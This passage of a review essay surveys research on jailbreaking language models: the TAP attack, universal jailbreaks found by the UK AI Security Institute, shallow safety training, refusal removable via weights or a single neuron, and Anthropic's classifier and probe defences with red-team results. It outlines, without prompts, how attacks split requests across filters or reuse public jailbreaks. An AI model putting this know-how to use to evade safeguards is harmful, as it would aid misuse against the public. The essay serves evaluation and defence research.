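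The gap between the columns reflects more than the attacker's persistence. All three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single requests, which is hard to explain if the only difference was that the attacker could keep trying. The two tests used separate sets of attacks, and some models may have handled one set better than the other.

Conley and Chang chose requests partly because those requests were likely to succeed, and some asked only for profanity or specialized advice. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have. The study therefore provides good evidence about safety training but little about how well a complete service resists such requests.

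A smaller test from the same month covered more serious harms. Pelrine and two colleagues at FAR.AI sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but under attack it complied almost every time, and its answers were nearly as capable as usual. The three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak already shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on every request.

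In a New York Times report of May 2026, republished by The Star as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University said of guardrails that "determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort". Fredrikson also runs Gray Swan AI, which helps companies secure AI systems, so he is in a similar position to Karbasi. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Claude has several layers of protection and that getting past one does not get an attacker past the others.

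The broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a range of harmful requests to the same model, and found one for every system whose safeguards it tested. By the end of 2025, there was much better support for Robust Intelligence's word "universal" than when the company first used it.

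The institute's data do not support another claim Karbasi co-signed in 2023, that more capable models are easier to break. In a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so it seems buyers can infer very little about a model's resistance from its capability.

### Where models have held up better

OpenAI researchers reported a more hopeful result in January 2025, the month of Cisco's R1 test. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning before they answered, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In many of the study's tests, the attacker's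 success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Most of these tasks had clear rules, so the model only had to check whether it was following them. Harmful requests are often less clear-cut. When the team used questions from an existing set of misuse requests, the attacking program often found a version that the rules did not plainly forbid, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop it. Human judges also often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. TAP's requests are of this kind, so the exception covers the case Karbasi and his co-authors studied. It also fits the February 2025 result in which their strongest attack succeeded against o1-preview on 56% of requests.

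Reasoning can still help a good deal. In otherwise identical tests, about half as many attacks in conversation succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast when reasoning was turned on. This result contradicts Cisco's suggestion in 2025 that R1's reasoning training had weakened its safeguards, and it comes from a cleaner comparison than Cisco had.

By mid-2026, some models were withstanding serious attempts to jailbreak them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken this reliably for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test.

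A model that holds up in one test may still be vulnerable. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports on its blog that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. If that account is right, the two results are compatible, because FAR.AI tested a model whose known weaknesses OpenAI had just fixed.

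### Is safety training shallow?

TAP's success rates do not show why safety training fails. Princeton University describes a paper in which lead author Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argue that this training is shallow in a precise sense. The paper won an award in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Qi also led the earlier study of how fine-tuning undoes safeguards.

Their explanation starts from the fact that each token a model writes depends on those before it. Safety training teaches the model to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. After a refusal, the rest of the reply is harmless anyway, so the training does little to change how the model continues. If something leads the model to begin by cooperating, little in its training makes it stop.

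This would explain why fine-tuning does so much damage, since a small change to the weights only has to disturb the opening. It also fits the hypothesis from Nelson's team at Robust Intelligence that safety training steers a model away from harmful answers without removing them.

Qi and his colleagues tried extending the training further into the answer, so that a model that has started badly learns to recover. These models resisted several attacks better. But Peter Henderson, one of the senior researchers, warned that tighter constraints make a model somewhat less useful, and his colleague Prateek Mittal said that deeper training was necessary but would not be enough by itself.

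Kazemi, Chegini and Safi at Apple found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that refusal in seven models of widely varying size could depend on a single neuron, one of the small computing units inside the network. The UK AI Security Institute reports that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that "now you can just do it from your phone".

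These last findings show that refusal is a small, removable part of a model, but an attacker needs the weights to exploit them, so they do not explain how TAP got past GPT-4 through the ordinary service. The Princeton account comes closer, because a lack of depth explains why a model that has started to answer carries on. But TAP worked by rewriting the request, and the account does not explain why the rewritten request did not trigger a refusal at the start.

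The model may also detect more harmful content than its refusals suggest. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained simple detectors, called probes, to read a model's internal activity as it wrote. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probes spotted harmful exchanges about as well as small filter models did, with almost no extra computation. The model evidently contained the information needed to recognise a harmful answer. On this evidence, the weakness lies at least partly in how the model acts on that information.

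### Does protection have to come from outside the model?

In the 2024 version of the TAP paper, adding Llama-Guard stopped few attacks. Anthropic has since put far more work into filters of this kind. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one filter to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer as the model writes it. The second filter addresses the TAP paper's objection about services that show their answers word by word. Anthropic trains both filters on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block.

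That system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Further testing showed that an attacker could sometimes make each half of an exchange look harmless, because neither filter saw the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a single filter that reads the request and the answer together. They then tried a cheaper two-stage version, in which a small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter.

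To compare the designs, they had people look for a jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Queries sent | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
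|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

The team reports that the single filter halved the rate of high-risk jailbreaks. But with counts as low as 13 and 2, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the two designs were equally strong. Although the last row shows zero, experts working outside the main testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

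The final design adds the probes. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic and used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single filter.

All the researchers worked at Anthropic, and a system that blocks every universal jailbreak may still let through an answer to a single question. Still, jailbreaks succeeded far less often than in 2023, when TAP needed about 32 queries for each success against GPT-4. Even the weakest of these filters allowed only one high-risk jailbreak per 53,000 queries. The newer figure uses a much stricter definition of success, but that probably doesn't explain a more than thousandfold difference.

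The result also bears on the main question the TAP paper left open, whether developers can protect a model without making its answers to harmless requests worse. For weapons of mass destruction, the answer now looks close to yes. This is an easier case, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for such details. Computer security is harder, since defenders and attackers often need the same help. The security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a gap in Claude's guardrails in this area, and the gap was still open weeks later. The New York Times report pointed out that closing it could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the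 final version worked.

Karbasi's former company was right that a separate filter can do what safety training alone has not. Its advice to get that filter from a third party has less support. Anthropic builds its filters for its own models, and the probes in its best design read the model's internal activity, which an outside supplier cannot see when the weights are secret. A business that runs an open-weight model can add both kinds of protection itself. One that rents a closed model can put another filter around it, but these results do not show how much that would add, and neither does Conley and Chang's study, which left filters out.

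Anthropic does not regard the problem as solved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". On that reasoning, a classifier that is good enough for one model can be too weak for a more capable one, because a single failure can do more harm.

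### Why the effort matters

The UK AI Security Institute thinks it is worth making systems harder to break, even if experts can break every one. By its figures, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system. On another, released six months later, jailbreaking for biological misuse took more than 7 hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak.

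Two systems are too few to show a trend, and progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work a company puts into its defences. This is consistent with the most likely explanation for R1's poor result, which is too little safety training.

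When an attack takes more effort, fewer people can succeed at it. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. A long attack also gives companies more chances to notice it, since they monitor their services for suspicious behaviour and ban accounts. An attacker who has to send thousands of messages is much easier to catch than one who sends about 29, the average TAP needed against GPT-4.

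The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities but not prevent it. Building a model with any given ability gets cheaper every year, so a dangerous ability that only the best models have today will later appear in models with weak safeguards or none. Governments and companies can use the delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

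Guardrails delay an attacker only for as long as the easiest way around them takes. An attacker who fails against Claude Fable 5 can switch to a model whose guardrails can be bypassed for under $300. An expert may need 7 hours to develop a universal jailbreak, but once it is public anyone can copy it. A company that runs its own model can then block the jailbreak, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot block it in copies that people have already downloaded. Pelrine's team also found that DeepSeek had not blocked a known jailbreak even in its newer model.

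Expert hours may also become a poor measure of difficulty. The people who broke Anthropic's two-stage filter had automated tools, and TAP had already shown how little effort an automated attack can take. If AI systems learn to do what the institute's experts do, an attack that now takes a skilled person 7 hours could require very little human work.
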